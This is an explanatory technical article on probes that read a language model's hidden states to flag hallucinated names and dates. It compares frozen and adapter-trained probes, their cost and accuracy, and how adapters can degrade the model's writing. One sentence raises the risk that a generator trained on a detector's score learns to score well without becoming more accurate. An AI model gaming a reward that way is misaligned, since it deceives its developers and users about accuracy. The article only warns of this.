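# Hidden-State Detectors of Unreliable Output and Their Effect on Language-Model Quality

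## What a hidden-state detector is and how it can change the model it monitors

A hidden-state detector is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model. As the model writes, the model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that users never see. The detector turns these numbers into a score for how likely the text is to be wrong. Developers want this score because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and looking everything up is slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches. Scoring the text from numbers the model has already computed adds almost no work by comparison.

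The *generator* is the language model being monitored, and the *detector* is any classifier that scores the generator's output for unreliability. Detectors usually look for *hallucination*, a word researchers use in two senses. Obeso and colleagues use it for a false statement about the world, such as an invented name, date or citation. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, use it for anything the supplied source does not support, even if it is true. In their example, the source is a passage about a man who can now afford a Nubian goat. If the generator's summary adds that the Nubian is a British breed, that is a hallucination because the passage doesn't mention it, even though the breed is British. A detector trained on one kind of label may be no good at finding the other kind of error.

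### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token covers just under four characters on average in a sample of English text (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which an imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

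Each token enters the model as a vector, or list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes the result. The running total after each layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, and its hidden states are lists of 4,096 numbers. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and hidden states twice as long. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into the probabilities for the next token.

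Later layers build on the hidden states, and the final probabilities come from them, so altering them for any purpose may change the text the model produces.

A token's hidden state depends on the prompt and on everything the model has generated so far. CH-Wang and colleagues note that a developer can reconstruct the hidden states afterwards by feeding the finished text back through the model. A detector can therefore run during generation or after it. Either way, it needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use the model only through a company's interface normally do not have.

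### The linear probe

The simplest hidden-state detector is a linear probe, and it fits on one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one chosen layer. The weights w are a list of numbers of the same length as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The bias b is a number added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that this token belongs to a hallucination.

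For example, suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the detector has weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and bias b = −0.5. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives 0.8. Adding the bias gives 0.3, and the sigmoid of 0.3 is about 0.57. The arithmetic is the same for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but with 4,096 weights and one bias.

The weights come from labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues had a second language model with web search go through the generator's answers, pick out names, dates, citations and the like, and mark each one as supported or not. Training then adjusts w and b until p is high on the tokens with bad marks and low elsewhere. (Any mistakes in the marking go straight into the probe.)

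The detector's designer must also choose which layer to probe, and theory offers little help. Obeso and colleagues put their probe 95% of the way up the model, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer Llama. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a different failure, in which responses get stuck repeating themselves. They tested nearly every layer of a Llama model of the same size and found that layer 15 gave the best advance warning for a probe that does not change the generator.

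*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers. In its set-up, training the probe does not change the model, because the training signal stops at the probe. A probe trained this way on a generator whose weights stay fixed is a *frozen probe*.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a linear probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly. If no weighted sum of those 4,096 numbers separates right from wrong, training w cannot find one. The alternative is to change the hidden states themselves.

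### Low-rank adapters, and two ways to measure drift

An *adapted probe* is trained together with the generator, so that the hidden states become easier for the probe to read. Retraining all 8 billion parameters would take a lot of computing resources, so developers mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* as a way to fine-tune with fewer. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. An input x that used to produce W₀x now produces W₀x + BAx, and training the generator changes only B and A.

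De Negri and colleagues use adapters of rank 16, meaning that the thin matrices are 16 entries wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, such an adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the generator's behavior until the first training step. Subtracting BA after training restores the original weights.

Adapters with few trainable numbers can still have a large effect on the model. Obeso and colleagues place a probe near the top of the model and insert adapters into all the layers below it, and each adapter's output feeds into everything computed after it. The detection objective rewards hidden states that separate wrong tokens from right ones, but on its own it does not penalize worse writing.

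Developers therefore add a second term to the objective. The *regularisation weight*, λ, is the share of the objective that goes to preserving the generator's behaviour. At λ = 0.5, detection and preservation count equally, and at λ = 0.01, preservation counts for 1%. Obeso and colleagues try two versions of the preservation term.

*Language-modelling loss*, or LM loss, is the penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token of a training text. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For example, a model might predict that "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" with probability 0.44 and with "that" with probability 0.08. The loss is 0.82 if the next token in the text is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that".

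*KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in this case the adapted generator's from the original's. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the adapted probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the adapted probability to the original one. The total is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If fine-tuning swaps the probabilities of "the" and "your" but leaves "all" and "that" unchanged, the KL divergence is 0.14. The LM loss on a text that continues with "all" is still 0.82, because it depends only on the probability of that word.

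Swapping the two distributions in the formula generally changes the KL divergence, so published figures that use different orders may not be comparable. Obeso and colleagues put the adapted generator first.

### AUC and recall

A developer tests a detector by running it on answers already known to be right or wrong and comparing the scores of the two groups. Here are ten invented answers, five wrong and five right, in order of score.

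| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |

*AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong item above a random right one. For example, five wrong and five right answers make 25 pairs of one wrong and one right. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 19 of them, the AUC is 19/25, or 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

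AUC describes the whole ranking, but a working system needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. At a threshold of 0.6, this detector flags three of the five wrong answers, so its *recall* is 60%. It also flags one of the five right answers, so its *false positive rate* is 20%. Detectors can be compared by their recall at the same false positive rate. Obeso and colleagues report recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is the share of wrong items flagged when one in ten right items is also flagged.

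The meaning of a false positive rate depends on what counts as an item. Obeso and colleagues score single names and dates, each by its highest-scoring token. At a 10% false positive rate, a long answer with twenty correct names and dates would draw at least one false flag about 88% of the time if the mistakes were independent. De Negri and colleagues instead set their threshold to limit the share of healthy responses that raise any alarm.

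They also show how a high AUC can mislead. The repetition loops they study always run until the response hits its length limit. A rule that only checks whether the response has hit the limit therefore gets an almost perfect AUC, but it can never give advance warning because the loop has already used all the available space.

### Three routes from the detector to the user

How much any of this puts at risk depends on how the developer connects the detector to the rest of the system.

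A detector may read hidden states without changing the generator's text. A frozen probe does this by reading the states as the generator produces them. Other designs also leave the text unchanged but take more computing time. *Grounding Probes* describes a separate observer model that processes the generator's text, with the probe on the observer's hidden states. The probe's own calculation takes less than half a millisecond, and nearly all the added time goes to running the observer. An adapted probe can also avoid changing the text if the developer keeps the original generator for writing and then runs its text through the adapted layers in a second pass, as De Negri and colleagues do.

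Alternatively, the detector and the generator may share weights that a developer has fine-tuned for detection by adding adapters. One pass through the model then produces both the text and a better detection score, which suits live monitoring. But the adapters are active on every token, so they may change any output, including poems or code that contain nothing for the detector to find. Obeso and colleagues describe a range of options, from linear probes that leave the generator unchanged to adapters trained without any term to preserve its original behavior, which noticeably reduced the quality of its writing in their tests.

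On the remaining route, the software or a developer acts on the score. The software might stop a response midway, or discard it and generate another. In one experiment by Obeso and colleagues, the system stops as soon as any token's score passes the threshold and answers "I don't know" instead. Such interventions change what users receive even if the generator's weights stay the same, and some of the answers they remove will be correct. A developer can also use the score as a training signal, for instance by rewarding the generator for responses that the detector rates as safe. This changes the weights, and the generator may learn to produce text that scores well without being more accurate.

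Detection trades off against output quality only when the detector shares weights with the model or its score triggers an action. Real systems can do both, as the "I don't know" experiment did by using adapters alongside its probes. Worse answers from such a system could be due to the shared weights or to how the score is used.

Reading the hidden states does no harm, but it is useful only if a person or a program acts on the resulting score. Deciding whether a detector is worth having therefore means checking both whether the generator stays as good as it was and whether the combined system, including its response to high scores, serves users better than the generator alone. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors for language-model agents, similarly distinguishes what a probe can detect in the hidden states from whether a fixed rule for raising alarms meets requirements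 on risk and usefulness. It treats fitness for deployment as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The first part requires comparing the generator before and after the change. A common measure is the *win rate*, how often a judge prefers the changed model's answer to the original's, where 50% means no difference. A frozen probe passes this test automatically because it leaves the generator unchanged.

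The second part is harder, and a frozen probe can fail it. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A detector with a strict threshold blocks 30 of the answers, half of them correct. The *attempt rate* (the share of questions answered) falls from 100% to 70%, while the *conditional accuracy* (the share of those answers that are correct) rises from 70% to 79%. Users get 15 fewer wrong answers and 15 fewer right ones, which may well be a good exchange for questions about drug doses but probably isn't for a pub quiz.

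## Detectors that leave the generating model unchanged

A frozen probe cannot make the generator worse, so it makes sense to test one before changing any weights. Training is quick even for an adapted probe, which takes more computation than a frozen one. Obeso and colleagues trained an adapted probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama in under two hours on a single H100 graphics processor. Most of the expense is labeling, which would cost about $15,000 for the roughly 22,000 long answers in their main training set, at about $0.70 per answer.

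### From prompts to labelled tokens

Training a probe requires text with many mistakes. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts for long factual answers, but many of those prompts drew vague replies with little to check. They wrote about ten times as many new prompts and called the set LongFact++. Most of the new prompts come from a list of 1,000 very narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions on each. Others ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts behind landmark American court cases. They chose landmark cases because the models often refused to discuss obscure ones, and a refusal contains nothing to label. Each prompt ends by asking for as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible.

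Five models answered the prompts: Llama 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may make fewer or different mistakes.

Claude 4 Sonnet checked these answers against the web. It copied out each name, date, quantity or citation word for word and marked it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Obeso and colleagues count the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true detail that a web search can't confirm goes into the training data as an error. Checking each answer took about 45 seconds, though many checks can run in parallel.

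The annotator is a language model too, and it sometimes hallucinates. It might flag an investment figure as wrong in a sentence about Facebook's early backers when the answer contains no such sentence. The software discards any extract that it can't match word for word to the original answer, which removes invented quotations but doesn't correct wrong judgments about real ones.

Other fact-checking systems split an answer into separate claims and look up each one. This is more thorough, but it rewords the claims, so it is not obvious which tokens in the original text should carry each claim's label. Names and dates can be marked directly in the text as spans of tokens. Each token in a span gets that span's label, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported, and every token outside the spans gets 0. Half the spans are at most five tokens long, and nine in ten are at most 13.

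The drawback of this choice is that many factual errors aren't in any single name or date. For example, "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real institution and a real year but may be false of the person described. In such cases the annotator sometimes marks the whole phrase, even though its instructions ask for the shortest possible extract. Obeso and colleagues admit that this blurs what an "entity" is. Marking the whole phrase does let the probe learn from some errors that a strict rule would have missed.

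### The loss function

The usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction is binary cross-entropy (BCE). For a score p, the penalty is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if the label is 0. A confident wrong score therefore receives a large penalty, and a confident right one receives almost none.

Scoring every token this way causes trouble when only part of a span is wrong. Suppose the model writes "born in 2002" and the true year is 2005. If the phrase splits into "born", "in", "20" and "02", only the last token is wrong, but all four carry the label 1. Suppose the probe gives them scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which are nearly ideal. The four penalties still add up to 6.3, and 6.2 of that comes from the three harmless tokens. Training would push those tokens' scores up, and the probe would learn to flag the words "born in".

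Obeso and colleagues add a second penalty that looks only at the highest score in each span. For the example above, that is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, so the probe has almost nothing to correct. If the year had been right, the same scores would cost −ln 0.1, or 2.3, because one high score anywhere in a correct span is a false alarm. The full loss combines the two:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in span s)

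The first sum runs over all tokens i, with labels yᵢ and probe scores pᵢ. The second runs over all marked spans s, with labels yₛ. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a marked span and 1 for the rest. Without this weighting, the ordinary words between the names and dates would dominate the first sum because there are so many more of them.

The weight ω balances the two penalties and rises from 0 to 1 during training. An untrained probe's highest score in a span falls on a more or less arbitrary token, so the token-by-token penalty dominates early and trains the probe at every position. Later, the span penalty trains it to rely on the tokens that best indicate the error. When ω reaches 1, the first sum has zero weight, so words outside the spans no longer affect training.

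### How good the labels are

Labelling mistakes distort both the probe and its test scores. In one check, a person looked up 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed on 84% of them. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. This check also can't detect spans that Claude failed to extract.

In a harder test, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation and then insert factual errors. The annotator caught 729 of the 904 inserted errors (80.6%), but it also marked as unsupported 15.8% of the unchanged details it extracted. Wikipedia facts are easy to look up, so the annotator may do worse on the details language models make up on their own.

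Missed errors and false flags cause different problems. The annotator correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, so all 175 misses were details it never extracted. In training, such details count as ordinary text with the label 0, so the probe learns to treat them as correct. The tenfold weight on marked spans reduces this effect, because each token of a missed error counts a tenth as much as a token of a labelled one. In testing, missed errors are not counted as errors, so a recall of 60% means that the probe detected 60% of the errors the annotator found.

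False flags limit how high a detector's measured AUC can be. A perfect detector would rank every truly wrong detail above every truly right one. Suppose half the details in a test set are wrong, and the annotator labels all of those correctly but also marks 15.8% of the right ones as wrong. The perfect detector would score these falsely flagged details no higher, on average, than the other right ones, so its measured AUC would be about 0.93. If only one detail in five were wrong, it would be 0.81.

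The probes actually scored above 0.85. This may mean that errors were common in the test answers, or that the annotator was more accurate on them than on the Wikipedia passages. The probes may instead have learned some of the annotator's mistakes. If a fact is true but obscure, a search may fail to confirm it, and the probe may well flag it for much the same reason. Obeso and colleagues have some evidence against this. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the test answers, the AUC of the probe for the smaller Llama rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923, whereas a probe that had learned Sonnet's mistakes should have done worse. But Opus and Sonnet come from the same company and may make many of the same mistakes.

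### How the frozen probe compares with simpler signals

A developer could instead measure the generator's uncertainty, which requires no labels. Obeso and colleagues compare their probes with three such measures.

Perplexity, for a single token, is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.08 has a perplexity of 12.5. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens, regardless of which one it chose. Both take almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates these probabilities when it generates text.

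Semantic entropy is meant to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. For each detail in a long answer, such as a name or date, the model writes ten alternative continuations from the point just before it. GPT-4.1 groups the continuations that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all ten have the same meaning. Generating ten continuations for every detail and comparing every pair takes far more computation than the probe.

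These are the AUCs for the two Llama models. LongFact and HealthBench (medical questions) require long answers, TriviaQA short ones, and MATH worked solutions.

| Test set | Generator | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 |
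| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probes easily outperform the uncertainty measures on long answers. The HealthBench result is the most encouraging, because the probes did as well there as on LongFact despite having no HealthBench prompts in their training data. The uncertainty measures do much worse on long text than on trivia. One likely reason is that a trivia question has one right answer, so uncertainty usually means the model doesn't know it, whereas a paragraph can continue in many ways that are all true.

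The case for the probe is weaker on short answers. For the smaller Llama, plain entropy outperformed it on TriviaQA, with an AUC of 0.938 against 0.918. The gap is wider at a 10% false positive rate, where entropy detected 86% of the wrong answers and the probe 76%. A developer who runs a small model on short factual questions might do better with entropy, which the model already produces and which needs no labels. For the larger Llama, the probe did much better than entropy. The TriviaQA scores probably overstate how well every method works, though, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

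The probes also did well on mathematics, which they never saw in training. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect something broader than invented names. They may be right, but solution length alone could explain part of the result. A solution has no marked spans, so its score is the highest score of any token in it. Longer solutions have more chances to produce a high score, and they probably go with harder problems. On the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the probe.

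Another option that takes little compute is to ask the model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination. This gave AUCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer the question helped only a little. The hidden states evidently contain information about errors that the models don't use when asked directly.

At a 10% false positive rate, the frozen probe on the smaller Llama detects 59% of the wrong details in LongFact answers, while perplexity detects 36%. In an answer with 20 correct details and five wrong ones, the probe would flag about three of the wrong ones and two of the correct ones. An editor would save a lot of time by checking only those five details. Software that deleted all five would remove two true statements and leave two false ones.

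The detector would probably perform somewhat worse in live use than in this test. The test evaluates only the spans that the annotator marked, so a high score on an ordinary word between two names doesn't count as a false alarm. In live use, nobody marks spans in advance, so software that reacts to any high-scoring token will react to those words too.

### Why short answers make poor training data

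Trivia questions come with answers, so a developer can easily label thousands of them. Obeso and colleagues found that a frozen probe trained only on such questions did not work well on long text. On LongFact answers from the smaller Llama, its AUC stayed about 0.10 below that of a probe trained on long answers, and adding more trivia questions did not close the gap.

Probes trained only on long answers lost little in the other direction, scoring within 0.05 of the trivia-trained probes on trivia. A developer whose product writes more than a sentence or two therefore has to pay for long-form labels, but they can cost less than $15,000. Obeso and colleagues trained separate probes for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral on 2,000 long answers each, about $1,400 worth of labels, and the probes that left the model unchanged reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact.

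Developers can also reuse labels from other models. An adapted probe for Mistral Small did about as well when trained on answers from the smaller Llama as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences in AUC within 0.02. The annotated answers are public, so someone building a probe for a different model could start with them and spend the labelling budget on their own test set. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) lists two methods, CCS and HaloScope, that train a probe on hidden states without labelled answers.

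### Richer heads on frozen states

The linear probe takes one weighted sum of one hidden state. A developer can relax both restrictions while leaving the generator alone.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear head with a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that takes several weighted sums of the hidden state, passes each through a nonlinear function and combines the results. It can therefore express rules that no single weighted sum can, such as one in which errors tend to occur when exactly one of two numbers in the hidden state is high. The perceptron, which is the only part that training changes, reads the hidden state at the same depth that Obeso and colleagues chose, 95% of the way up the model, and gives a score for every token.

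Using a larger network instead of a linear probe risks overfitting. A linear probe on the smaller Llama has 4,097 parameters. A network with 256 units in its first layer has more than a million in that layer alone, so it can memorise the annotator's mistakes far more easily. The network would need testing on labels from a different source before anyone could trust a small gain.

A head can also use the hidden states of more than one token. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in a passage and computes its score from a weighted mixture of their hidden states. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses such probes to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer will be wrong, and reports that they outperform linear probes. Replacing yes-or-no labels with graded targets between 0 and 1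 helped in some cases and made no difference in others.

The researchers also compared layers in the same experiments. They trained attention probes at the first layer, the last layer and three points in between, and the middle layer was the best in all six sets of results. In one set, the AUC was 0.75 at the first layer, 0.85 in the middle and 0.80 at the last. The middle is far from the 95% position, but the tasks differ, and the best layer for predicting a mistake before the answer begins may not be the best for detecting one already written. A developer can test every layer, because one pass over the training text yields all their hidden states and fitting a linear probe to each takes little extra work.

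*Cross-Layer Attention Probing* reads all the layers together and looks for a pattern across them, which avoids having to choose a single layer. For the smaller Llama, the software has to keep 131,072 numbers per token available while the model generates text, instead of 4,096.

The designer of a detector that gives one score to a whole answer also has to decide when to take the reading. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes a reading taken just before the answer begins from one taken at the second-last token, when the model has processed nearly all of the answer. An early reading could save the computation spent on generating a bad answer, but it can't identify which sentence is wrong because the model hasn't written any yet.

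The attention-probe figures aren't comparable with the LongFact ones because they measure how well a probe predicts one verdict per question, while Obeso and colleagues measure how well a probe finds the bad details inside a long answer. Any head on frozen states is also limited because the generator computed those states to predict the next token, and its training didn't reward keeping information about errors in a readable form.

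### An adapted copy that only scores

On LongFact, adapters raised the AUC for the smaller Llama from 0.854 to 0.894. A developer can get this improvement without changing what users read by generating the text with the original model and using an adapted copy only to score the finished text.

This works only if the copy can judge text that it did not write. Obeso and colleagues tested a much harder case. They trained an adapted probe for each of five models and used each probe to score the other four models' answers. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of the writing model's own probe on the same kind of test. If Mistral can judge Llama's text with so little loss, a lightly modified Llama should easily be able to judge the original Llama's text.

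The 0.894 in the main results is the score of an adapted model reading the original model's text, because the original models wrote all the test answers before any adapters existed. The result therefore applies directly to a separate scoring copy. Applying it to a single adapted model that both writes and scores is an extrapolation, because the adapters may also change which mistakes the model makes.

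In the cross-model results, larger models made better detectors, whichever model had written the text, though they also had larger adapters, which could explain part of their advantage. Every detector did better on answers from small models than on answers from large ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned and so can't recognise as true. This would make a small model a poor choice for checking a large one.

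The drawback is that the copy has to process the whole conversation again, including the prompt, which roughly doubles the computation. The added delay is smaller than that suggests, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Still, the score normally arrives after the answer is finished. To stop a bad answer halfway, software must send the text to the copy in pieces while the original is still writing.

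### Switching the adapters on and off

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) is designed to detect harmful content on devices such as phones, which have no room for a second model. It keeps a single model in memory and adds adapters that are off while the model is chatting, so the text is exactly what the original would have written. For a check, the software turns the adapters on and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a small classifier, which scores the prompt, the response or both. The adapters have to stay separate from the main weights, because merging them, as is common with LoRA, would prevent the software from switching them off.

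LoRA-Guard needs little extra storage, since its adapters and classifier add only about 10 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Llama Guard 3, a separate model for the same job, has 8 billion. On test data similar to its training data, LoRA-Guard caught 88% of harmful items with a 15% false positive rate. Llama Guard 3 caught 52% with a 3% false positive rate, so LoRA-Guard was flagging items much more readily. In an ablation, Elesedy and colleagues also found that the adapters did better than a classifier on the unchanged states, much as Obeso and colleagues found for hallucinations.

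The results did not carry over well to other data. On prompts that OpenAI had collected for testing moderation tools, the same detector had a false positive rate of 51%, compared with 17% for Llama Guard 3. Elesedy and colleagues blame the training data, in which rather mild content is labelled unsafe. There is also reason for caution about using the design to detect hallucinations. Of the 14 categories of harm, the detector did worst on misinformation about ethics, law and safety, the category closest to factual error, although the measure they use also tends to be lower for rare categories.

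LoRA-Guard saves memory, but it still has to process the conversation a second time. In each attention layer, every token produces two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find and collect information from it. The software stores these vectors in a key–value cache so that adding a token doesn't require processing the whole conversation again. LoRA-Guard's adapters change the hidden states and therefore the keys and values, so once they are on, the model can't reuse the stored cache and has to start again from the first token.

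*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying the adapters only from a certain point onward. The original model writes its answer as usual. The software then appends a short instruction that calls for a check, and the adapters act only on that instruction and the model's reply. Every token before the instruction keeps its original hidden state, so the existing cache remains valid and the original model can continue using it afterwards.

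The speedup grows with the length of the conversation. With T tokens already in the cache and n new ones, the work before the first word of the check grows in proportion to T × n, compared with (T + n)² for ordinary adapters. For a 4,000-token conversation and a 20-token check, these come to 80,000 and about 16 million. Real speedups are smaller, partly because the adapted model must still generate its evaluation. Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, each writing a 16-token evaluation. The checks ran two to seven times as fast as with ordinary adapters for prompts of 250 tokens, and more than 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts. The whole exchange speeds up less, because generating the original answer takes just as long as before.

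Activated adapters were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Across seven tasks and four models, the median difference was zero and the average was 0.6 points in favor of the ordinary adapters, though results on individual tasks were very noisy. Ordinary adapters can change the representations of earlier tokens to make relevant information easier to find, while activated adapters have to use them unchanged. Greenewald and colleagues think this is why activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank.

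One of their adapters is close to a hallucination detector. Given a four-token instruction after an answer, it returns a digit from 0 to 9, where 0 means 5% confidence that the answer is right and 9 means 95%. Its average error was 0.49 steps, or about five percentage points, compared with 0.50 steps for an ordinary adapter. The targets were confidence estimates from another calibration method, so the error measures how well the adapter imitates that method, and only indirectly how often it is right about the answers.

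Developers can already run this in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version in which the original model and the adapters reuse parts of each other's cache. Checking a prompt before the model answers it therefore takes little extra computation, because the original model can reuse the cache that the check created.

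Activated adapters can't provide adapted hidden states for scoring each token of an answer. They are off while the model processes the answer, so the hidden states of those tokens are unchanged, and a probe on them is equivalent to a probe on the frozen model. Once the adapters are on, the model can attend to the finished answer and judge it as a whole, which would suit a system that decides whether to show an answer at all. Marking a wrong date in a long paragraph with the accuracy of an adapted probe requires running the whole paragraph through the model again with the adapters on. To mark the date during generation, without that second pass, the developer has to leave the adapters on while the model writes.

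## Fine-tuning the model for detection: what is gained and what is lost

Leaving the adapters on while the model writes can change its text. Obeso and colleagues measured this effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training the adapters for detection alone improved the detector somewhat but made the model much worse.

### How joint training works

Training uses the same labelled answers as for a frozen probe. The probe head (the weighted sum and the sigmoid) stays 95% of the way up the model, and every layer before it gets adapters. The adapted model processes each labelled answer, the head scores each token, and the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels.

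The software then works backwards from the loss to find how each trainable number should change to reduce it. With a frozen probe, this calculation stops at the head's weights, w and b. In joint training, it continues through the hidden state into the adapters that helped produce that state. *RAGognizer* (2026) trains its detector the same way.

For a token with label y and score p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the hidden state h is (p − y)·w. Training therefore pushes the hidden states of wrong tokens in the direction of w and those of correct tokens in the opposite direction.

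In the earlier example, the hidden state h = (2, −1, 0.5) and weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) gave a score of 0.57. If the token belongs to a hallucination, one gradient descent step of size 1 changes h to about (2.34, −0.87, 0.07), and the score rises to 0.74 even though w and b stay the same. Real training can't change a single hidden state directly. It can only change the adapters, which act on every token, so the same change has to raise the scores of hallucinated tokens and lower those of correct ones.

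### Why the text changes

The layers above the head have no adapters, but they also take the altered hidden states as input, and the output matrix converts their result into probabilities for the next token. Suppose, in the example, that the upper layers pass h on unchanged and that the output matrix scores some word by the third number alone. The word's score then drops from 0.5 to 0.07, for reasons unrelated to whether the word belongs there.

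A change to h would leave the text unchanged only if it kept all the words' relative scores the same. The smaller Llama's output matrix computes 128,000 scores from the 4,096 numbers in h, so very few changes would do this.

The altered states also affect later tokens, because attention carries information forward from earlier ones. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside detection, an adapter meant to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more factual on politically sensitive questions. When the adapter acted on every token, the model wrote incoherent text because each new token built on increasingly distorted states. The text was coherent when the adapter acted only on the token being predicted. Detection adapters also act on every token, though they do far less damage.

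The detection loss doesn't prevent any of this, because it depends only on the scores and the labels. During training, the adapted model writes nothing and only processes finished answers from unmodified models (all five of them for the two Llamas), so it could lose the ability to write a decent paragraph without any effect on the loss.

The head also learns from other models' text but then has to judge the adapted model's own. *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running language models on local devices, addresses this by training twice. It first trains the adapters on labels for the original model's answers, then discards the heads and fits new probes to the hidden states of the fine-tuned model's own answers. This precaution is sensible and is cheap for questions with known answers, but for long answers it would require paying for a second round of labels.

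### How much better the detector gets

Adapters improved detection on LongFact for all five models that Obeso and colleagues tested. Recall here is at a 10% false positive rate.

| Generator | AUC, frozen probe | AUC, adapted probe | Recall, frozen probe | Recall, adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.588 | 0.680 |
| Llama 70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.820 | 0.873 | 0.536 | 0.621 |
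| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.895 | 0.543 | 0.665 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.575 | 0.676 |

Suppose an editor checks ten answers from the smaller Llama, each with 20 correct details and five wrong ones. The frozen probe would flag about 29 of the 50 errors, and the adapted probe about 34. Either probe would also wrongly flag 20 correct details, and the adapted probe would still miss about 16 errors.

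Obeso and colleagues broke down the smaller Llama's results by category, such as people, dates and organizations, and found that both probes performed about equally well across them, so the improvement doesn't come from just one kind of detail.

The gains on HealthBench's medical questions were almost the same as on LongFact, but the gains on trivia were larger. The probe's recall on the smaller Llama rose from 76% to 91%, while plain entropy reached 86%. Entropy therefore outperforms the probe on short questions only when the model has not been fine-tuned.

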